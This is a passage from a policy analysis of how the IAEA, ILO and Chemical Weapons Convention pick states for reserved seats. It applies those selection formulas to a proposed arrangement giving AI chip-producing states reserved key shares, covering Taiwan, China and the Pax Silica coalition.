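The scheme has seven items. Assessors give each state a mark of up to 7 on every item, multiply each mark by the item's weight and add the results. Power production and industrial capability has a weight of 7, as does the fuel cycle. Safety and research have 5 each, international collaboration and other applications 3 each, and natural uranium 1. The weights add up to 31, so a perfect score is 7 × 31 = 217. Uranium can contribute at most 7 of those points, or about 3 per cent, although Belgium, which circulated the paper,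 had claimed seats for uranium producers four decades earlier.

Delegates thanked both countries and agreed on neither paper. They did think that an expert group might make progress.

### The expert group's list

The Board had agreed to set up that group in June 1995, and two successive Japanese ambassadors, Akao and Ikeda, led its consultations. The group's list of criteria appears in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). It arranges about seventy indicators under seven headings. A round bullet marks indicators that could be measured as quantities if suitable statistics existed. A triangle marks those that assessors could answer yes or no, or perhaps grade in some other way. A diamond marks those that would be difficult to evaluate in their current form. The table gives examples of the first two kinds.

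| Criterion | Measurable | Yes/no or graded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors; capacity, in total and per person; nuclear share of electricity; operating experience | Ability to design, build and decommission reactors; ability to make major components |
| Source material and fuel cycle | Uranium production; enrichment capacity; tonnes of spent fuel reprocessed each year | Exploration for nuclear materials; recycling of plutonium; waste treatment and storage |
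| Radiation protection and nuclear safety | None | Independent regulator; monitoring system; staff training |
| Research and development | Papers; patents; researchers with doctorates; research budget | Relevant university programmes |
| Nuclear applications | Amount and types of radioisotopes produced and used | Use in medicine, farming, hydrology and industry |
| International collaboration | Training courses hosted; experts lent to the Agency; payments to the Agency | None |
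| Safeguards and non-proliferation | None | Membership of the NPT; safeguards agreement; export guidelines |

About half the indicators are measurable, and nearly all the rest are yes/no. Only two are marked with diamonds: a state's commitment to promoting peaceful nuclear energy and its commitment to universal nuclear disarmament. The second could have embarrassed states at the top of the ranking, since half of the ten that the Board treats as the world's leaders have nuclear weapons, which the NPT allows them to keep for now.

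The group also put question marks beside financial contributions to the Agency and the whole heading of safeguards and non-proliferation, to show that members disagreed about including them. The list does not record who objected. Counting financial contributions favours rich states over skilled ones, and counting NPT membership would have lowered India's score for rejecting the treaty, however good its reactors were.

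The question marks also reflect a disagreement about what a reserved seat is for. A state's treaty record is irrelevant if the seat exists to bring in expertise, but it matters a good deal if the Board is choosing states to judge whether others have kept their nuclear promises. Article VI refers only to technology, though France, Britain, Mexico and Egypt had all wanted it to cover conduct or purpose as well.

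The yes/no indicators also hardly distinguish between the leaders, though they do separate states with a nuclear programme from states without one. Any plausible candidate for tenth place has a regulator, trains its staff and uses isotopes in its hospitals. To decide between two such states, the Board would have to use the measurable indicators, which give different rankings. For example, the list includes both the number of power reactors and their share of a country's electricity. The United States has the most reactors, but France gets a far larger share of its electricity from them.

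Ikeda's group reached what the Board's chair called "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but could not agree on the weights.

### Why the weights decide the ranking

Two invented states show how much depends on the weights. Norvia has many power reactors, builds them itself and mines no uranium. Sutland has one of the world's great uranium industries and makes good nuclear fuel, but has only a small power programme. Suppose assessors have marked both on the seven items of the 1989 scheme and nobody disputes the marks. The table compares the 1989 weights with an alternative set that differs only in its weight for uranium.

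| Item | 1989 weight | Alternative weight | Norvia's mark | Sutland's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power production and industry | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other applications | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural uranium | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total with 1989 weights** | | | **133** | **112** |
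| **Total with alternative weights** | | | **133** | **154** |

Norvia wins by 21 points under the 1989 weights, but Sutland wins by 21 under the alternative weights. Sutland has 105 points before uranium and gains 7 for each unit of uranium's weight, so the two tie when that weight is 4.

Both sets of weights are defensible. Norvia's diplomats would say that Article VI is about technology, and that mining ore takes less of it than building a reactor. Sutland's would answer that producing source material is the only activity named in the Article, so the drafters can hardly have meant it to have a weight of 1 out of 31. More evidence about either country would not settle the disagreement. Kazakhstan is a real state with a profile like Sutland's. It leads the world in uranium mining and makes fuel pellets, but has had no working power reactor since 1999.

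In April 1997 the Board's chair tried to save the expert group's work by leaving the weights out. He doubted that agreement on them was "absolutely necessary or perhaps even possible", and proposed that the Board use the group's list as guidelines when it designated members. The proposal was part of a package that would also have abolished the worldwide top ten and given each area a fixed number of designated seats, seventeen in all, so that states would have had to outrank only others in their area. The guidelines were to apply only once the whole amendment took effect.

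Guidelines without weights would have settled some cases. If one state is at least as good as another on every indicator and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. With seventy indicators, though, this will seldom happen between two states close enough to compete for the same seat. Leaving out the weights also doesn't make the list neutral. If the Board simply gave a point for each indicator on which a state did better than its rival, the fuel cycle, with about twenty indicators, would count about five times as much as radiation protection and nuclear safety, which has four. Reactors would count several times over, since a country with many of them will usually also have a large capacity and long operating experience.

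Still, an agreed list would have given a state that lost out something to cite, and required the Board to consider evidence that other members could also see. That would have partly met Egypt's 1956 request for proof. The package failed along with the rest of the chair's proposals. According to the IAEA record, delegates at that autumn's General Conference heard that the Board had discussed it alongside a rival African proposal without reaching agreement.

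### India and the railways

The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, faced the same difficulty in 1919. They gave governments twelve of the 24 seats on its Governing Body and reserved eight of the twelve for the states "of the chief industrial importance", a phrase they also left undefined. The organisers of the first conference, in Washington that autumn, drew up a list of eight with the help of statistics on industrial workers, horsepower, railways and merchant shipping. Some figures were totals and others were relative to population or area.

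India was not on the list, and its delegates protested. Its industrial workforce was among the largest in the world, but so was its farming population, and its railways covered a vast territory. The country looked like one of the leading industrial states when measured by totals, but barely industrial when measured per head or per square kilometre. The same problem arose half a century later in the choice between counting a country's reactors and measuring their share of its electricity. The organisers had no principle for deciding it, and neither did Ikeda's group.

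Unlike the IAEA's statute, the ILO's constitution sent disputes about industrial importance to an outside body, the Council of the League of Nations. In 1922 the Council recognised Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Britain, India, Italy and Japan as the eight states of chief industrial importance. Switzerland, which had held one of the original places, dropped out. India has kept its place since.

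Today ten states hold reserved places among the 28 government members: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The constitution requires an impartial committee to consider any question about the selection before the Governing Body decides, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the organisation's full conference. The procedure has not kept the list up to date with industrial output. South Korea manufactures more than Britain, France, Italy or Brazil but is not among the ten. In 1986 the conference voted to abolish the reserved places, but the amendment needed ratification by at least five of the ten states that hold them and had not taken effect nearly four decades later.

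The ILO rule measures a country's general industrial importance. It worked once, when an excluded state with a good case forced a decision within three years, but it has worked badly as an ongoing measure.

### Counting chemical industries

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a narrower test. Its Executive Council has 41 members serving two-year terms, and Article VIII divides the seats among regions. In each region a set number of seats go, "as a rule", to the states with the most significant national chemical industries, as shown by "internationally reported and published data". Sixteen seats fall under this rule, with three in Africa, four in Asia, one in Eastern Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five in the group of Western European and other states.

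The reason for favouring industry resembles the case for chip producers. Inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites, so the states with many plants bear most of the burden and could do most to obstruct inspections. The negotiators kept the measurement simple. A state has to rank high only within its own region, so nobody must compare Brazil's industry with Poland's. Chemical firms also sell what they make, and governments and trade bodies publish the sales figures, so a country that makes fertiliser can be compared with one that makes medicines. Nuclear technology has no such common unit for comparing a tonne of uranium, a reactor design and a well-run regulator.

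The Convention leaves room for argument because it does not specify whether "significant" means output, exports or the number of plants, and it lets each regional group take "other regional factors" into account. In practice, the ranking of the leading states has rarely been close enough for this to matter. France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States have sat on the Council more or less continuously, as have China, India and Japan, without anything like the IAEA's decades of negotiation over criteria.

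The main failure came in Eastern Europe. Russia has the region's largest chemical industry and had long held a seat, but in November 2023 it stood against Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine for three vacancies and came last. Its forces were fighting in Ukraine at the time, and Western governments were accusing it of poisoning opponents with nerve agents. The words "as a rule" and "other regional factors" left the other members free to vote as they did, whatever the published figures on Russian chemical output showed.

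## Which states would qualify for reserved chip shares

Chip-producing states should be easier to rank than nuclear ones, because firms sell AI chips on a market, as they do chemicals, and analysts publish estimates of how much each firm sells. Each stage of production has a clear leader, usually by a wide margin. Ranking the states below the top places is harder, as is choosing which stages to count.

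A fair test of the IAEA formula can use its 1957 version, which reserved places for five world-leading states rather than today's ten, because so few states make AI chips that even five places are hard to fill.

### The leaders at each stage

American firms design nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates shipments from company accounts and analysts' reports, and combines different chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, the designers it tracks shipped the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s. Nvidia accounted for 61%, Google 20%, Amazon 10%, AMD 5%, and Huawei, the only Chinese firm it tracks, a little over 3%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at 65.5% in the next quarter, but the split between American and Chinese firms remains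 about 97% to 3%.

Most of these estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and the ones for Amazon are the least reliable. Epoch also leaves out every Chinese designer except Huawei. *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, an article in The Decoder, cites the research firm IDC's count that Chinese firms shipped 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025, about half of them Huawei's. If the other half were as powerful as Huawei's, China's share of the world total would still be only about 7%.

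Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of leading-edge fabrication. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States do most of the rest. Which company is "most advanced" depends on the measure. Intel and Samsung both had chips on sale from their newest "2-nanometre" processes in the first quarter of 2026, but TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that TSMC's first such chip would not go on sale until the third quarter.

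Ranking states by contract chipmaking revenue gives another order, with Taiwan first, China second and South Korea third. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), which includes old processes, gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5% of the market, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. The three Chinese firms in the top ten, including SMIC, together took in more than $4.7 billion in the quarter, against Samsung's $3.26 billion. Much of the Chinese revenue comes from parts for laptops, displays and power supplies, which is no evidence that a country can make AI chips. Zeng (2026), an IDC analyst, defines the industry more widely and expects TSMC to have 44% of it in 2026, which still puts Taiwan first.

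South Korea leads by almost as much in high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's CXMT raised its share of the wider DRAM market from 4% to 10% in a year, but it has no measurable share of high-bandwidth memory.

Most advanced packaging is done in Taiwan. TSMC essentially controls capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that most leading AI chips use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor output. Most leading-edge processors go into phones and computers. Drafters would therefore learn more about which states could hold up the supply of AI chips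 from packaging and memory than from fabrication.

The Netherlands leads in lithography because ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Netherlands gained 11 percentage points of the whole lithography market between 2019 and 2024, roughly what Japan lost. The available totals for other tools are less reliable. MarketsandMarkets, a market research vendor, estimates in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Companies* that five firms hold 56–66% of the whole equipment market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

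| Stage | Leading firms | Leading state | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States, about 97% | China, about 3% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, about 90% | South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, over 80% | United States, 18% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Taiwan, nearly all | none close |
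| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands, all extreme ultraviolet machines | Japan, older machines only |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States | Japan |

### Three lists from one formula

Combining the stages into one ranking raises the problem of how to weight them, which the IAEA's experts could not solve. A cruder rule avoids most of this problem: any state whose firms lead a counted stage gets a place, and the remaining places go to states with a lesser role. The table applies this rule to design alone, to design and fabrication together, and to the whole chain. North America and the Far East need no area place because each always has a state among the five.

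| | Design only | Design and fabrication | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most advanced | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, United Kingdom | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan |
| Western Europe | among the five | Ireland or United Kingdom | among the five |
| Middle East and South Asia | Israel or India | Israel or India | Israel or India |
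| South East Asia and the Pacific | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore or Malaysia |
| Latin America | no real candidate | no real candidate | no real candidate |
| Eastern Europe | no real candidate | no real candidate | no real candidate |
| Africa | no real candidate | no real candidate | no real candidate |

Only the United States and China earn their places on the design list through measured shares. No other state's designers sell enough AI chips to have a measurable share, so the other three places are a matter of judgment. Taiwan has firms that help American designers: Alchip is among the outside partners on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI, and MediaTek works with Google. South Korea has two start-ups with their own AI chips, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Britain has Arm, whose processor designs are used alongside AI chips in many data centres. Israel, Japan and Canada could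 each make a case for any of these three places.

Adding fabrication to the criteria moves Taiwan up to second and removes Britain, which has no leading-edge factory. Japan joins the top five because of Rapidus, a company that the Japanese government set up with industry to make 2-nanometre chips and that has yet to sell them in volume. That is a weak basis for inclusion, and a drafter who counted only chips already on sale would have to choose another state.

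Counting the whole chain brings in the Netherlands for lithography and strengthens Japan's claim, because nearly every advanced factory uses Tokyo Electron's machines. It also excludes China if "most advanced" means leading at some stage, since China leads at none. But "most advanced" can also mean having firms at every stage from design to tools, which China has and Taiwan and the Netherlands do not. Under the 1989 scoring scheme for nuclear states, that breadth would have earned a high total, and China might well have come second to the United States. The area places would not help China, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would already represent the Far East.

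A whole-chain list with only five places would leave out China, the state best placed to build a large supply of chips outside the arrangement. That is a strong reason against such a list, regardless of the technical case for the Netherlands.

Component spending isn't enough to rank these states either. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. South Korean firms supplied about four-fifths of that memory, so they received roughly half of all component spending. Processor dies and packaging, Taiwan's specialities, made up less than 30%. By cost, South Korea contributes more to an AI chip than Taiwan does. But TSMC's customers have almost no alternative supplier, whereas SK Hynix's can at least try Samsung or Micron. The component figures also leave out the designer's profit,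 which is the largest part of the price of an Nvidia chip and goes to the United States.

### Areas with nobody to nominate

In nuclear technology, every area has had a state to fill its place, but some areas have no state that helps make AI chips. Applied literally, the formula would produce ten shares on the design list, eleven on the design-and-fabrication list and ten on the whole-chain list. In each case, three shares would go to states with no part in making AI chips.

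Latin America's best claim is in assembly and testing. Mexico assembles many of the servers that house AI chips, and Costa Rica has long hosted an Intel assembly and test operation. In Eastern Europe, Russia has processor designers, but they depended on TSMC until it stopped supplying them in 2022. In Africa, Morocco has a plant that packages chips for the car industry. The most advanced of these states would hold the same reserved share as the United States despite having no advanced chip industry.

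Israel is a real candidate from the Middle East and South Asia. It has an Intel factory, a foundry (Tower) that ranked seventh in the world by revenue in TrendForce's count, and many of the engineers at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that develops Trainium. But Israel belongs to no area at the IAEA, because its neighbours have not accepted it into theirs. A chip arrangement that used the Agency's areas would exclude Israel in the same way, and the area's place would probably go to India.

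South East Asia and the Pacific has stronger candidates. Singapore has several foundries and a large Micron site, and Malaysia is one of the main centres for packaging and testing, though neither does much leading-edge work.

A drafter could set a minimum, so that an area with no qualifying producer gets no reserved share and competes for elected ones instead. Alternatively, the drafter could broaden the definition of "producing" to include the minerals that go into chips, much as the IAEA's definition includes uranium mining. This would give Africa a candidate, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the largest miner of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. But China would gain the most because it refines almost all of the world's gallium, which would work against balancing the list. A minimum is simpler, and it avoids giving a state a reserved share just for owning a mine.

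### Firms and borders

In 1957 governments owned or closely controlled most nuclear technology, so there was little doubt about which state a reactor programme belonged to. But chip capability belongs to companies that work across borders.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors at its Arizona factory in 2025. Nvidia, an American company, designed them. The first wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Fabrication would count for the United States if the rule goes by where the factory stands, and for Taiwan if it goes by where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

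The list of qualifying states depends on whether companies are assigned to states by the location of their factories, headquarters or owners. Ireland has no large chip company of its own, but Intel makes processors there with extreme ultraviolet machines, so a rule based on territory would give Ireland a better claim to a place for fabrication than Britain or, for now, Japan. Micron is American but makes much of its advanced memory in Japan and Taiwan. Arm has its headquarters in England, and its majority owner, SoftBank, is in Tokyo.

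India's rank would change the most depending on the measure used. India is home to a large part of the world's chip design workforce (Aryan, 2025, *India not part of US-led nine-nation semicon supply chain coalition*), but those engineers mostly work for foreign firms, which own the designs. India might therefore be among the first five states by number of engineers, but it would not place at all by sales of Indian AI chips. It met the same difficulty at the ILO in 1919.

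Drafters could partly settle which states qualify by looking at what each would have to do. Only the state where the designer is established can reliably order it to put a guarantee processor beside the AI chip, and inspectors can enter the plant where workers load the signers' public keys only if the state where it stands lets them in. Design should therefore count for the company's home state, and fabrication and packaging for the state with the factory. Credit for the Arizona chip would be split between the United States and, for its packaging, Taiwan. The definition of a chip-producing state as one whose territory or firms take part would then work without assigning each chip to a single state.

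Counting legal power over chip production as well as its location would credit the United States at almost every stage. Washington already claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, and has used it to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. For some purposes, then, the United States has legal power over production in Taiwan.

New factories will move some of the credit abroad, but equipment sales suggest the shift will be slow. North American chipmakers and foreign firms building there bought $10.9 billion of equipment in 2025, 20% less than in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026), which reproduces SEMI's figures, lists South Korea's purchases at $25.8 billion. Subtracting every other region from the world total leaves about $31.5 billion for Taiwan.

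### China under export controls

China was the largest buyer of chipmaking tools, spending $49.3 billion, more than a third of the world's total. It also gained market share between 2019 and 2024 in six kinds of equipment, including etching, deposition and packaging tools, according to CSET. The Chinese government has wanted its own supply chain for years, and American restrictions since October 2022 have made the need urgent. Those restrictions stop Chinese firms from buying the best AI chips and some of the machines to make them. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

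Export controls complicate any ranking by technology, because some of the states at the top are holding down the rank of a state below them. The Netherlands would owe its place on the whole-chain list to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and China would miss a place partly because ASML is not allowed to sell it those machines. Chinese diplomats would almost certainly notice that the list partly reflects the export policies of the states that would hold reserved places.

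Most suppliers stopped nuclear trade with India after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and India went on to build its own reactors without them. The Board kept designating India, which did not need to be among the top states in the world because it was the leader of its area. China cannot rely on this rule on the chip lists because it shares an area with three of the leaders.

China's output is also hard to verify. Epoch warns against taking its confidence ranges for Huawei too literally, since it has no revenue figures for the company. Its estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is close to IDC's 812,000, but the two may draw on some of the same sources. Even a correct count would not show where the processors came from. Huawei reportedly obtained a large number of its processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply in 2024. A state that wanted a reserved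 share for fabrication would have to disclose production records, and China's chipmakers have good reason to hide theirs from the countries that restrict them.

### Taiwan and the safeguards precedent

Taiwan leads in both fabrication and packaging, but it is not a member of the United Nations and few governments recognise it as a state. The IAEA has dealt with Taiwan for more than half a century without treating it as a member.

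The Republic of China, the government in Taipei, joined the Agency when it was founded. In October 1969 an agreement came into force that put its research reactor under safeguards, as the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969) records. In February 1971 the Board approved a request for a second agreement, between the Agency, Taipei and Washington. It covered materials, equipment and facilities under a 1955 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Taiwan. On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic. The second safeguards agreement took effect in early December, and within days the Board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China at the Agency.

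Taipei lost its membership, including its vote in the General Conference and any chance of a seat on the Board, but the inspections have continued to this day. Agency documents refer to "Taiwan, China", a label that took some time to settle. One Agency report still listed "China, Republic of", and a 1977 United Nations note reminded its readers that Taipei had represented China only until October 1971. Beijing did not take up China's membership until 1984, so for twelve years the Agency inspected reactors in Taiwan while the government it recognised there took no part in its work.

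Taiwan's six power reactors, all running by 1985, never earned it a place, though Australia has held a designated seat without any.

The precedent therefore provides half of what a chip arrangement needs. It shows that inspectors can work for decades in a territory whose government has no vote, provided that a state with influence there joins the agreement. Nvidia or the American government could make inspection a condition of sending designs to TSMC, just as the 1971 agreement attached safeguards to American nuclear supplies. In Taiwan, American influence mattered more than the agreement itself. Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon while under safeguards, and American pressure closed the research reactor in 1988, after a senior scientist in the programme had defected.

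The Agency's practice lacks the other half, a share in the decisions, but other organisations offer better models. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", with the same rights as other members. It takes part in some regional fisheries commissions as a "fishing entity". In each case the members based eligibility on what an applicant controlled, such as a customs border or a fishing fleet, and set aside the question of statehood. A treaty that reserved shares for "chip-producing economies" could do the same. Beijing might not agree, however. It joined the World Trade Organization a few weeks before Taiwan did, when relations were easier, but in recent years it has blocked Taiwan from even observing the World Health Organization's assembly.

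If Taiwan were left out, China would take its place on the whole-chain list as the next state in line. Attributing Taiwan's production to China, as a literal reader of "Taiwan, China" might, would change the lists even more. China would then lead the world in fabrication and packaging because of factories it does not govern and that the United States is committed to helping defend. American negotiators would not sign a treaty that could be read that way, so its drafters could not simply adopt the Agency's label and leave the statistics to the secretariat.

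A third possibility is to give the share to TSMC, since Aarne and Petrie can imagine a large company holding a vote. A key share is a number, so the mathematics is the same whether a state or a company holds it. But TSMC operates under Taiwanese law, and Beijing would probably regard its share as Taipei's.

### Pax Silica and other groups of chip states

Governments have already begun to form coalitions around the chip supply chain. The largest is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains among its partners. Its first membership list is a little uncertain, because the State Department announced a coalition that included the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but neither signed the founding declaration at the Washington summit, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The seven signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel,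 Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

Pax Silica grew quickly. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, counted 25 signatories by August 2026, and some other countries signed only a separate statement on AI's opportunities. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) and Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* together name 24 members, including the Netherlands, Germany, India, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Qatar and the Philippines. The European Union joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). India was initially left out, which surprised some people there.

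The Pax Silica coalition includes every state on the five-member whole-chain list except Taiwan. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that Taiwan has only guest status. This is similar to the IAEA's solution, because the coalition can consult the world's most important chipmaking territory without having to decide its political status. China is outside the coalition, which aims to reduce reliance on it.

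Pax Silica is also much wider than any list of chip producers. Panama is a member because AI hardware passes through its canal, Kazakhstan and Chile have minerals, and Qatar and the Emirates have energy and money and want data centres. None of the 24 named members is African, even though the coalition counts mines and ports as part of the chain. This is some evidence that the empty places in the formula reflect the industry rather than one narrow definition.

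In mid-November 2026, ten members formed an inner group by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure together and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text. The signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the group includes two Gulf states that make no AI chips but, at least at first, not the Netherlands. Outlook India reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. The signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies to protect, which could help anyone drafting a key arrangement because it will require them to agree on where the AI chip supply chain begins and ends.

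Pax Silica has no published criteria for membership. The United States invites partners, for diplomatic reasons as much as technological ones. A drafter could use Pax Silica's member list as a first guess at which states matter, but could not borrow its method of selection.

The "Chip 4" group, which the United States proposed in 2022, was the closest match to the producers on the lists. Its proposed members were the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together cover every stage of production except extreme ultraviolet lithography. South Korea hesitated because its memory makers had large factories in China. Officials from the four met by video in February 2023, with Taiwan taking part as an equal, and the group has done little in public since.

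## Deciding who designates, and when a state can be refused

Whichever stages of chip production a drafter counts, some body has to decide which states meet the criteria. At the IAEA the outgoing Board does this, so states that already hold designated seats help decide whether they keep them.

### Incumbents as judges

A state outside the Board cannot vote on the list of designated members, even if it believes it has overtaken one of them. The designated members also have a reason to protect one another, because a government that disputes another's rank invites questions about its own. In 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", and the United States had described the designated seats in similar terms in 1969.

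A state can join the Board most easily when no other state has to give up its seat. Mayhew recounts that when China took up its IAEA membership in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an amendment adding a tenth place for the world's leaders in nuclear technology, to make room for China. China has sat on the Board since that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. By 1984, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years and had received none.

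Still, the designated members cannot keep their seats by their own votes alone, because the 22 elected members could outvote them on any designation. Iran's phrase is therefore incomplete, since the membership perpetuates itself only while enough elected members agree.

In 1994 the Philippines tried to get the IAEA's wider membership to debate how the Board designates members. IAEA's *Request for the Inclusion in the Agenda* (1994) contains the Philippine memorandum and a draft resolution. A proposed secret ballot would have let small states vote against powerful ones anonymously. The Conference adjourned the debate on 23 September without acting on that proposal, according to IAEA's *Designation of Members of the Board of Governors* (1994).

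### South Africa loses its seat

The elected members have used their numbers against a designated state at least once. South Africa had helped to draft the Statute and mined a great deal of uranium. It had held a designated seat since 1957, first as the leading state in Africa and the Middle East and later in Africa alone. It was on the list of twelve that the Board sent to the General Conference in August 1976, which is reproduced in the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976).

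The Conference met in Rio de Janeiro seven weeks later, and South Africa was first challenged in the committee that checked credentials, the papers showing that a delegate speaks for a government. The IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1976) summarises the argument. Nigeria wanted the committee to reject South Africa's papers because the white minority government did not represent most South Africans. It added that the committee should take into account members' responsibilities under the Statute. The Soviet Union, India, Romania, Kuwait and East Germany agreed. The United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Canada replied that the committee should look only at whether the papers were in order, though Britain and Canada also condemned apartheid. The Soviet delegate then asked the committee to reject the papers of Chile and South Korea as well. Castro Madero, the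 Argentine who chaired the Board, warned that the Conference should leave political matters to other bodies, according to the committee's record published by the IAEA.

On 28 September the Conference accepted everyone's credentials and considered a draft resolution from 24 members about South Africa's Board seat. It adopted the resolution without a vote, though the president noted that some members had reservations (IAEA, *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting*, 1977).

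IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976) prints the resolution, in which the Conference called apartheid a flagrant violation of the UN Charter and declared that the South African government "totally lacks any claim to be representative" of Africa's legitimate interests. The Conference also noted that South Africa and the rest of the continent did not cooperate at all on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It asked the Board to review the yearly designation in this light and report back in 1977. The resolution did not dispute that South Africa was Africa's most advanced nuclear state.

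South Africa answered the same day. In its statement, in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), it argued that Article VI required the Board to consider nuclear technology, the production of source material and location. "No other criteria are relevant," it said, adding that no resolution of the General Conference could change the Board's duty. It warned that the Agency could ignore its Statute "only at the risk of its own destruction".

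In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa. Both states were members of the Board when it made this decision. South Africa's term ran until September, and Egypt had won an elected seat in Rio with 67 of the 69 valid votes.

Egypt's promotion left its elected seat empty. The General Conference gave the seat to Senegal, which won 75 of the 76 valid votes and agreed to serve only one year to avoid upsetting the rotation, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). Africa lost no seats as a result of the change.

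### A political decision in technical form

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984), a joint report by the Board and the Director General, the Board had decided to designate Egypt "as the most advanced Member State for the area of Africa". The same report states that South Africa had run a 20-megawatt research reactor since 1965 and a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1971. It made its own fuel for the reactor and was producing about 6,000 tonnes of uranium a year. The first of its two large French power reactors had also started up by 1984. Egypt had one small research reactor, supplied by the Soviet Union. Egypt would not have ranked ahead of South Africa on any of the criteria that governments had proposed for measuring technology.

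South Africa therefore had the better legal argument. The resolution relied on the idea that a designated member represents its area, but the word "representatives" appears in Article VI only in relation to elected members. A designated member only has to be located in the area. The Statute also has a separate penalty for misconduct in Article XIX, under which the General Conference can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but only by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation. By declining to designate South Africa, the Board avoided these stricter requirements.

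The critics still had a serious argument. If the area seats exist so that every region can make its needs heard, a member that has no nuclear dealings with its region is a poor choice, however good its reactors are. Zaire's delegate objected that the South African government could not speak for Black South Africans, let alone for the entire continent, and that the Board was making apartheid look respectable. These are reasons to change the rule or to suspend South Africa openly, but they do not make Egypt the most advanced nuclear state in Africa.

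Article VI gave the Board no way to refuse South Africa over its conduct, so the Board had to make a doubtful claim about technology. Because "most advanced" was undefined, nobody could prove the claim unlawful. But if one place on the list can depend on politics, outsiders have less reason to trust the others.

The result also depended on no Board member having a veto. In October 1974 a majority of the UN Security Council had voted to expel South Africa from the United Nations, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed the proposal. All three sat on the IAEA Board in 1977, where each had one vote.

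### A seat with no terms for return

South Africa remained a member after losing its seat, but its relationship with the Agency got worse. In 1979 the General Conference rejected its credentials, and it had not tried to attend again by 1984. It stopped paying into the Agency's voluntary fund for technical assistance after 1979, and at the end of 1983 it owed $682,115 to the regular budget. Talks about putting its new enrichment plant under safeguards stopped in 1980 and resumed only in 1984. Meanwhile, South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons with uranium from the pilot plant, which inspectors never saw. The Board's decision didn't cause the weapons programme, which was older, but the case does show that taking away a state's vote puts little pressure on a government that already makes its own material.

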